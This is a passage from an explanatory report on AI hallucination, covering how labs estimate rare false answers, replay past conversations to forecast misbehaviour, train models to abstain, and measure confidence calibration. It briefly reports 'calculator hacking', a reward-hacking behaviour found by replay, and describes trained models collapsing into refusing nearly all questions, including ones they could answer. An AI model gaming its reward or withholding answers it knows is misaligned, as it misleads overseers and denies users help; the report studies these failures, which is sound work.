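This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A lab that finds no false answers in *n* conversations can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. After a million conversations with no false answers, the rate could still be 3 in a million, which would mean 1,500 false answers a day at the hypothetical volume of 500 million daily answers used in the earlier exposure example.

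By the same formula, a million conversations would give the lab a 9.5% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of catching a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. For a 95% chance, the lab would need 30 million conversations.

OpenAI's floor for its experiments, 1 in 200,000 messages, is consistent with this arithmetic. OpenAI sampled about 200,000 conversations from each of the three older models, so a failure at that rate would appear once per sample on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

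A new kind of failure has to be even more common to be found, because somebody must notice a pattern. Williams and colleagues looked for new misbehaviour in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and assumed, generously, that their audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. Even so, they could rule out only behaviours more frequent than about 1 in 35,000.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get past the limit by extrapolation. A model's answer varies from one attempt to the next, so a question that drew a good answer once may draw a bad one on the fiftieth try. They estimated the probability of a bad answer for each question, which gives information even when the test itself produced no bad answers. Then they looked at how the highest probabilities rise as the set of questions grows. Let *p(n)* be the probability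 that only one question in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, they found that roughly

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k)

where *C* and *k* are constants that they fitted to the ten riskiest questions in the test. Each time *n* grows tenfold, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions about people who share a name, the riskiest 1% of questions draw a false accusation at least once in 1,000 attempts, and the riskiest 0.1% at least once in 100. If *p* is the probability of a false accusation, −ln *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, when the share of questions shrinks tenfold. If it falls by a third with each of the next two tenfold reductions, it reaches 3.1 and then 2.0. The lab would then expect the worst of 100,000 such questions to draw a false accusation about 13% of the time.

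Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the risk from the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. These forecasts are rough, but a lab that sees no failures in its test has few other ways to estimate the risk.

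The method assumes that users will ask the same mix of questions as in the test and that the pattern continues beyond the range of the data. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to a thousandfold increase, and real use can exceed a test by far more. The pattern may well hold when a rare failure is an extreme case of a common weakness, such as confusion between namesakes, but is much less likely to hold when the failure has a separate cause, such as one mistaken web page. The forecast also doesn't identify which untested questions will fail, so the lab can't use it to correct those answers.

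Testing for factual errors would also take more work. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues specified a bad answer in advance and read its probability directly from the model, which takes little computation. A tester could do this with "he was convicted of sexual assault", but for errors that nobody has thought of, the lab would have to generate perhaps 100 answers to each question and check the facts in all of them.

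Another option is to produce rare failures on purpose and study them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) is a benchmark that compares methods for generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which collects failures by ordinary sampling and then fine-tunes the model on them. The baseline still requires enough sampling to find some failures first. The benchmark also detects behaviours such as profanity by matching text patterns, which can't identify a false date.

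### What replay costs and who can do it

OpenAI says the main expense is a one-time investment in infrastructure, after which it can reuse the conversations and graders. Computing costs still grow with the number of conversations, and detecting failures half as frequent requires twice as many. In the study, a reasoning model at a high effort setting graded every reply. A grader checking for factual errors would also have to look up each claim.

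The sample includes only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study also left out business accounts, access through other companies' software, and conversations with attached files. The sample therefore does not include cases where a lawyer uploads a court judgment and receives a false summary.

The forecasts also go out of date as people change what they ask. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a behaviour often changed more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this. They now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

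To check a forecast, a lab must keep its measurements fixed, which it may not want to do while improving them. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software since making them. It promised to prioritize such checks in later cards.

Outsiders have no production traffic to replay. The nearest public substitute is WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

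For misalignment, outsiders have a further disadvantage because they cannot read the model's full reasoning. Without it, the average prediction error on WildChat rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Lacking the reasoning would matter less for factual errors, since anyone can check a published claim against other sources. An outside group could replay WildChat today and compare the factual error rates of several companies' models, though the questions would be from 2023.

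### Whether replay is proactive

Replaying a random sample of conversations is proactive, because nobody has to have suffered or reported a failure first. Replaying GPT-5's conversations exposed calculator hacking, which first appeared in the next model. Replay does depend on an earlier release, which seems to support Microsoft's claim that a company can learn only from public use, but it needs only the users' questions from that release.

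When OpenAI replays flagged conversations, it counts how often GPT-5.6 repeats the error a user reported and how often it makes any error. The first count checks whether the reported error has been repaired, and the second can reveal errors that no one has reported.

Replay also comes close to the test proposed earlier for the blindness reading, in which a lab lists the failures it expects and somebody later checks the list. However, OpenAI checks its own predictions, and it counts behaviours rather than injuries. Its results so far are evidence against blindness for common kinds of misbehaviour, but they don't settle the question for rare factual errors.

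When a company releases its first product of a kind, it has no earlier conversations to replay. Data from an older product may be a poor substitute, as Google's trials of AI Overviews on typical search queries showed. People ask a new product different questions, partly to see whether it will fail.

A forecast prevents harm only if the lab acts on it. Replay predicted that some kinds of misalignment would become more common with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not consider the increases particularly high-risk and released the model. It noted that fabricated facts were very rare overall and that its grader for them was imprecise.

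## Training models to say they do not know

A lab that measures or forecasts too many false answers can train the model to abstain when it is unsure. The best-known argument for this is in a September 2025 paper by three OpenAI researchers, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements almost certain, and that the tests developers use to judge models then reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for the journal *Nature* and adds experiments.

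### Why pretraining produces false statements

The argument starts by comparing two tasks: writing a true statement, and judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can do the second after a fashion, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement, and a tester can count each statement above a cut-off as "true". Suppose the tester uses a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones. OpenAI proves that, apart from two corrections,

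share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it misjudges

A model that cannot tell a person's real birthday from the other 364 dates will also write wrong dates. This holds when two corrections are small. The first is small when false statements far outnumber true ones. The second is small when the model's probabilities match how often such text occurs, a form of calibration that pretraining encourages.

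For facts that follow no pattern, the paper replaces the share of misjudged statements with the singleton rate, which a lab could measure. This is the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

An estimate by Alan Turing links the two figures. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, 20 of them of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of facts that appear once estimates how often a question will concern a fact that the model has never seen. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, but it errs on those it never saw because it imitates text that usually gives a date.

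In full, the bound is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

where *W* is the number of possible wrong answers and *N* the number of training examples. For birthdays, 2/W is about half a percentage point. The next term is about 1.5 points for 100 million examples but 12 points for a million. With perfect calibration, a singleton rate of 20% thus guarantees an error rate of about 18% in the first case and only 8% in the second, so "at least about 20%" is a fair summary only for very large collections.

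The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that questions come up as often as they do in that text, and that each answer can be written in only one way. Real text contains mistakes, which would probably raise the error rate. The bound implies little about facts that the data repeat, such as countries' capitals, which models rarely get wrong. It also doesn't explain every hallucination. Books and articles tend to be mentioned in many places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

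### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, gave an earlier version of the bound but did not cover abstention, so its title does not mean that nothing can be done. The 2025 paper does cover abstention, and OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. The paper's counterexample is a program that answers from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, says "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates. The program does not violate the theorem because it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, abstaining where ordinary text would give an answer. Post-training can move a model away from ordinary text in the same way.

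Other theorists have proved that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. OpenAI's counterexample is consistent with this result because it avoids errors by answering very little. It is still unclear how many useful answers a practical model has to give up, which depends on how well it can recognise its own ignorance. OpenAI points out that recognising ignorance can be easier than knowing the answer. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge each case.

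### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right then gets *p* points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining however small *p* is. This is true whenever abstaining scores no more than a wrong answer and some guess has a chance of being right. It also applies to models with search when the search doesn't settle the question.

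OpenAI looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an abstention might score 3 or 4, lower than the 5 or 6 that a fair answer with factual errors might score.

The effect of tests on models is less certain than the mathematics, because it depends on developers choosing models and training methods by their test scores. That is plausible, and Kalai and colleagues show how it could happen. They gave four leading models the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Errors fell for all four models, but accuracy also fell, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

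### A penalty that sets the threshold

The proposed remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and minus t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence that the tester wants the model to have before it answers. With confidence *p*, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model that wants points should therefore answer when its confidence exceeds *t* and abstain otherwise. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the first penalty as 2.)

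| Confidence in the answer | Expected score at t = 0.75 | Expected score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| 80% | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Artificial Analysis's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is the case t = 0.5. Such penalties are much older than language models, and some school exams use them. The proposal adds that testers should state the penalty in the question, in mainstream tests as well as hallucination tests. One model can then do well under different penalties by adjusting how readily it answers, whereas hidden penalties favor a model that answers freely under one rule and a model that often abstains under another. With the scoring unchanged, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's average score on SimpleQA from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

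Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people who use a chatbot rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. They note that a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. In ordinary use, a model has to infer the stakes from the conversation, and a test that includes them in the prompt does not measure whether the model can do this.

### How much of the improvement came from abstaining

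On SimpleQA, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses one point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51. If each loses three points, they score −56 and −201. Under either penalty, both models would have scored higher by abstaining from every question.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports a rerun that nearly isolates the effect of abstaining. Each model answered the questions as written, then answered them again with an instruction to make its best guess. The newer model appears there under its developer name, GPT-5-mini.

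| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini was wrong almost as often as o4-mini when both had to guess, so nearly all of its advantage came from abstaining. Per hundred questions, abstaining withheld 5.8 right answers and avoided 55.9 wrong ones, or almost ten wrong answers for each right one. This is strong evidence against the futility reading of the reactive view, because the model already tended to abstain before any user complained. The ratio would be less favourable on easier questions, where more of the withheld guesses would be right.

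### Teaching abstention by example

OpenAI does not describe in the paper how it trained GPT-5-mini to abstain, but academic researchers have published several methods. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on questions paired with the replies they want, including some that say "I don't know". In R-Tuning, they first ask the model the questions, then replace the answers it got wrong with "I don't know".

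The training examples have to match what the model knows. If developers attach "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered, they train it to withhold the answer. Examples made for one model may therefore be wrong for its successor. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites findings that abstention learned from examples carries over poorly to other subjects and that later fine-tuning can erode it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that, in experiments with models that search the web, refusal rates stayed at around 10 to 13% when the researchers varied the share of refusals among the examples.

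### Three-way rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The program can score the same three outcomes as the proposed tests. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and, for a wrong answer, a penalty that depends on the stakes. For homework help, it suggests a penalty of 1, so the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. For medical diagnosis, it suggests a penalty of 100, so the model needs 99% confidence to answer.

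*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested different rewards for abstaining on two small models, Qwen-3-4B and Granite-3.3-2B. The questions came from medical entrance exams and had four options, with "I don't know" added as a fifth. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. If abstaining earns *r*, answering has the higher expected reward when the model's confidence exceeds (1 + *r*)/2.

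| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained | Granite: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16% | 15 / 6 / 78% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41% | 0 / 0 / 100% |

Before this training, and with the extra option available, Qwen answered 65.4% of questions correctly and 27.3% incorrectly. Training with the highest reward reduced wrong answers by 17.0 points and right answers by 17.4 points, a far worse trade-off than GPT-5-mini's. It may still be worthwhile for medical questions, where a wrong answer can do much more harm than a missing one. The test set had only about 100 questions, so chance could move many of these figures by up to ten points.

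The method did not carry over to maths problems with free-form answers. Granite almost never said "I don't know", so the reward had nothing to reinforce. Training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining left it at 66% right, 34% wrong and no abstentions. Jha and colleagues then taught it to abstain by example before the reward training, replacing a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", and it ended at 35% right, 26% wrong and 39% abstained. They compare this with the untrained model, which was wrong on 54%, and report that errors fell by half. Compared with the model that had only the reward training, it gave 8 fewer wrong answers per hundred and 31 fewer right ones. This comparison is rough because the two runs used different rewards, but it suggests that abstaining lost many more right answers for each error avoided.

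### The hallucination tax

Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models better at reasoning, usually with problems that all have a checkable answer, so a reply of "I don't know" never receives a reward. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) uses the term "hallucination tax" for the resulting drop in a model's willingness to refuse questions that have no answer. The model may instead invent a missing condition and solve the resulting problem. A later training stage meant to improve something else can therefore partly undo a model's training to abstain, which is a reason to repeat factual tests after each stage.

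The proposed fix is to add unsolvable maths problems to the training data. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) built on this idea in *Abstain-R1*, using a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). One of their problems defines *x* and asks for x² + y without defining *y*. They trained the model first on about 4,600 worked examples, then with reinforcement learning on a mixture of 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. On an unanswerable question, the reward was 0.3 for saying "I don't know", plus 0.7 if a second model judged that the answer also identified what was missing. On an answerable question, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

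Liang and colleagues report that the trained model still performed strongly on answerable questions and handled unanswerable ones much better than the model they started from. They describe its results on the unanswerable ones as competitive with those of larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

For answerable questions, Abstain-R1's reward is higher for a wrong guess than for "I don't know", the reverse of what Kalai and colleagues recommend. The model therefore learns to spot defective questions but has no incentive to say that it doesn't know the answer to a sound one. This could help a lawyer who asks for a summary of a judgment and forgets to attach it, but it would do little for someone who asks about a real but obscure bylaw.

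### Models that stop answering

Granite's abstention rate rose from 7% to 78% and then to 100% as the reward increased. *To Answer or to Abstain* reports an even sharper change in search models trained by reinforcement learning from scratch, which refused 99.9% of questions when the reward for refusing was only 0.05.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen under a rule that should produce sensible caution. If the model's average chance of being right on the training questions is below the threshold *t*, answering everything loses points, and the quickest way to improve the score is to answer less often across all questions. If the model decides whether to answer using an internal signal shared by all questions, it also stops answering the ones it knows.

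Once a model has stopped answering hard questions, further training does little to make it start again. The training update towards or away from answering contains the factor P(1 − P), where *P* is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when *P* is one half and about 0.001 when *P* is 0.001, so a model that hardly ever answers gets almost no signal that some of its answers would be right. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, but its effect shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve appears to show progress.

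Che and colleagues produced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using trivia questions. On 500 questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but that model began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

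The condition fits Jha and colleagues' results, although they did not set out to test it. Without the extra option, Granite got 46.8% of the medical questions right. It kept answering at the 37.5% threshold, which is below that accuracy, and mostly or entirely stopped at the 50% and 65% thresholds, which are above it. Qwen got 67.5% right, just above the highest threshold, and did not collapse. By this reasoning, a lab that wants a model to answer only when it is at least 90% confident would be taking a risk if it trained on questions that the model gets right less than 90% of the time.

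One solution is to train with easier questions. Che and colleagues prefer to have the model answer every question during training and state its confidence. They reward both accuracy and honest confidence, and apply the threshold only after release. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of the questions with 94% accuracy.

Training can also make a model answer too often. A common method compares each reply's score with those of other replies to the same question and divides the differences by their spread. If seven of eight replies are abstentions and one is a wrong answer, the wrong answer gets the same adjusted score whether the penalty was 1 or 9. The model then learns to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%, whatever threshold the developers intended. Total refusal is easy to notice before release, but developers who intended a 90% threshold could mistake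 the extra errors from a 50% threshold for ordinary inaccuracy.

### Users who want an answer

Even a well-trained model has to decline some questions, and Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argued in a 2025 essay for The Conversation that the public would not accept this. Live Science ran the essay as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. According to Briefly's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, Xing wrote that users accustomed to confident answers would probably leave if ChatGPT admitted ignorance on even 30% of queries. He added that establishing whether a model is certain enough takes more computation than guessing, and that cheaper hardware would not remove the difference.

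Xing and OpenAI agree that incentives favour guessing, but OpenAI attributes those incentives to scoreboards, which researchers can change, while Xing attributes them to customers. If Xing is right, a new scoring rule will not make customers buy a cautious chatbot.

The 30% figure seems high for everyday use. OpenAI found a major false claim in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers to prompts from ChatGPT. Suppose that 50 of a model's 1,000 answers would be false, and that it withholds 60% of these and, by mistake, 5% of the good ones. It would decline to give 30 false answers and about 48 good ones, or 8% of the total. That is well below 30%, but the model withholds more good answers than false ones, even though it rarely withholds a good answer by mistake, because good answers are much more common.

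The companies' behaviour also counts against the strong form of the objection. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it declined to answer half the questions on SimpleQA, and Google sells Gemini 4 models with a guessing rate of 4%. Both cases show that a company can sell a model that often abstains on hard questions. They don't show that users like abstention, since people choose a chatbot for many reasons.

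Xing's point about computation applies mainly to methods that produce several answers and compare them. A model that has learned to abstain can do so in its first reply. OpenAI also says that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

A model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question instead of answering confidently or simply refusing. If asked for Kalai's birthday, it could say "sometime in autumn", which is true and may be enough. Liang and colleagues' reward for naming the missing information has a similar purpose, since the user can then supply it. Three-way scoring has no category for a partly useful reply, so it gives a model little reason to learn to give one.

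### Errors that a model can sense

Abstention can prevent a false answer only if something in the model distinguishes that answer from a true one. Models often hold more of this information than their replies show. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. It measured, before the model wrote anything, how much more strongly the model favoured the most likely opening of an answer than the most likely opening of an abstention. When one question of each kind was picked at random, this difference was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, with a range from 11% to 41%.

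Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components in earlier layers tended to favour answering, while those in later layers favoured abstaining, often too weakly. A small separate program that read the activity of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model alone, with fewer than half as many mistaken abstentions. Better training could perhaps correct the same errors, though the study used small models and questions with no available answer.

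Training a model to say it does not know does not prevent falsehoods it has learned with confidence. If the training text repeats a misconception, or a rule has changed since the text was collected, the model may give the wrong answer with as much confidence as it names a country's capital. A search system that confuses two people called MacIsaac may be just as confident, because it has web pages that appear to support what it writes. Raising the confidence threshold for answering withholds more of the uncertain answers, right and wrong, but does not stop these confident errors.

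Experiments with stated penalties suggest that overconfidence is common on hard questions. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models that abstaining would earn 90% of the credit for a right answer, so they should answer only when more than 90% sure. All four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining, which means that more than one in ten of the answers they gave were wrong.

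## Measuring a model's confidence and acting on it

Instructing a model to answer only above 90% confidence works only if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Training a model to abstain also sets the same threshold for every user. If each answer came with a reliable confidence estimate, a hospital could withhold everything below 95% while a quiz app using the same model showed everything above 40%. A user who saw "60%" beside a filing deadline could look the deadline up.

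### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 60 are right. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 20 points. To calculate the calibration error for a whole test, the tester sorts the answers into bands of stated confidence, often ten, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. If the model also gave 300 answers at 95% confidence and got 285 right, that band has no gap, and the calibration error for all 400 answers is 5 points, or 0.05. The figure depends partly on where the tester draws the bands.

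The Brier score needs no bands. It is the average of

(q − a)²

where *q* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The 100 answers at 80% score 0.28. At 60% they would have scored 0.24, the lowest score that any single number could get for them, so the way to minimise the Brier score is to state the true chance of being right.

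A calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. If it gets 30% of questions right and gives every answer 30% confidence, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. That requires higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

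### How well calibrated recent models are

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private questions with four options each and had them state a probability with every answer. Picking at random and stating 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about level with a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, although it was among the newest Google models in the test. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these are not pure measures of calibration.

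A quarter of the questions were unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Most models sensibly stated about 25% confidence on these.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) found larger gaps between confidence and accuracy on a task closer to office work. Models from six companies answered 41 questions, three times each, about a folder of invented financial documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, averaging 98.5, and 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 94.5 on the answers it gave a confidence of 90 or more, and 95% of those were right. With irrelevant documents added, Sol was overconfident by about 17 points and Fable 5 by about 5.

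With the irrelevant documents present, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80. However, the grading program had marked some correct answers wrong, such as "$8.4M" where the reference read "$8.4 million". Correcting this in a provisional regrading lowers the share to about half, though Sánchez found many confident errors under every scoring method.

Both sets of figures come from outside the labs, and neither test included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Labs have measured calibration before. When OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, every model it tested overstated its confidence, according to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026). Nobody can calculate calibration from the shares of wrong claims that OpenAI reports for newer models, or from Anthropic's net scores, because neither involves stated confidence. AA-Omniscience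 can't be used to calculate it either. Jackson and colleagues use the word "calibration" for a model's tendency to abstain, but a model that rarely guesses could still state badly wrong confidence levels for the answers it gives.

### Where the number comes from

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Extra model calls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities of the words in the answer | An average probability | None | Different wordings share the probability |
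| Stated confidence | A request for a number from 0 to 100 | The number | None, if asked along with the answer | Usually too high |
| Self-check | The question and the proposed answer | The probability that the model's next word is "True" | One, very short | Relies on the model's judgment of its own answer |
| Agreement | The same question, repeated | The share of answers that match | About ten | Misses errors that the model repeats |
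| Semantic entropy | The same question, repeated | The spread of meanings among the answers | About ten, plus comparisons | Misses errors that the model repeats |
| Probe | Activity inside the network | An estimated chance of being right | None after training | Requires access to the network and labelled answers |

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. These probabilities are most useful when an answer can take only one form. On 2,487 medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports a Brier score of 0.09 for GPT-4o's token probabilities and 0.10 for its stated confidence. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability, so a model can look unsure of a fact when only the phrasing is uncertain. Models that reason before answering can look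 too sure, because their reasoning has usually settled the answer before they write it down. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a calibration error of 0.36 for token probabilities in such a model.

You can ask any chatbot to state its confidence as a number, but *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that this number follows the model's willingness to commit to an answer more closely than the answer's chance of being right. On hard questions, a model's stated confidence can be far from its accuracy. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified. It got fewer than 7% right, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 66 points.

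Repeated answers avoid relying on what the model reports about itself. If it gives the same answer ten times, it probably isn't guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined this idea by comparing meanings and ignoring differences in wording. The simplest version of their method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
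2. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Software takes the share *p* of answers in each group and adds up −p ln p over the groups.

In one of their examples, a model was asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. It sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. If six of ten answers were G12C and four were G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.3 if all ten differed. Semantic entropy isn't a percentage, so a developer needs answers of known accuracy to work out what error rate a given value implies.

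Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.70 for the self-check and 0.69 for entropy calculated from exact wording. The grouping step can be too strict. It once treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, which made a model look unsure of a date it knew. Longer texts also require more computation. To check a biography, Farquhar and colleagues split it into claims, generated questions about each claim and had the model answer every question three more times. A biography with seven claims therefore needs at least 21 extra answers.

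A probe is a small program that uses activity inside a language model to estimate the chance that the model's answer is right. Xi and colleagues trained one on 10,000 trivia questions. On four sets of factual questions, its calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the model's stated confidence. The probe mostly distinguished questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, and was little help in picking the right answer from several to the same question.

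### Rewards for accurate confidence

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is an early account of a model losing calibration in post-training. Newer work finds the same problem in training for reasoning, which usually rewards only correct answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy rose, but so did the model's confidence in its wrong answers.

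Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence with each answer and subtracted the Brier term from the reward:

reward = a − (q − a)²

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 50%, they earn 0.75 and −0.25. A model with a chance *p* of being right maximizes its average reward by stating *p* as its confidence, and that average is then p². Because p² rises with *p*, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If only calibration were rewarded, a model could get full reward for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which earns nothing under the combined reward.

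They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions with supporting paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary facts. The table compares the result with ordinary training.

| Training | Accuracy on similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other question sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
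| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the calibration error on questions similar to those in training was 37%. This equalled the share of wrong answers, as it would for a model that reported complete certainty every time. Adding the Brier term almost removed that error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On other kinds of question it halved the error to 21%, which is still large for anyone who wants to set a confidence threshold. Answers also grew from 92 to 249 tokens because the model analysed its own uncertainty. Without that analysis, answers took 113 tokens and the error on similar questions was 9%.

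Later work has found limits to this approach. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that on programming tasks, even models trained for calibration tend to state the same few confidence values whether their answers are right or wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that this happens because reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model already produces, so a model that never writes "35%" can't learn when 35% would be right.

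Xi and colleagues got round this by replacing the confidence stated in the model's own sample answers with their probe's estimate, then training an earlier version of the model on the edited text. In one sample, the model gave York instead of Glasgow as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The researchers changed 85 to 66 but left York in place, because the training was meant to correct the confidence and not the facts. On question sets that the training had not used, the calibration error fell from 54 points to 11.

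### Selective answering

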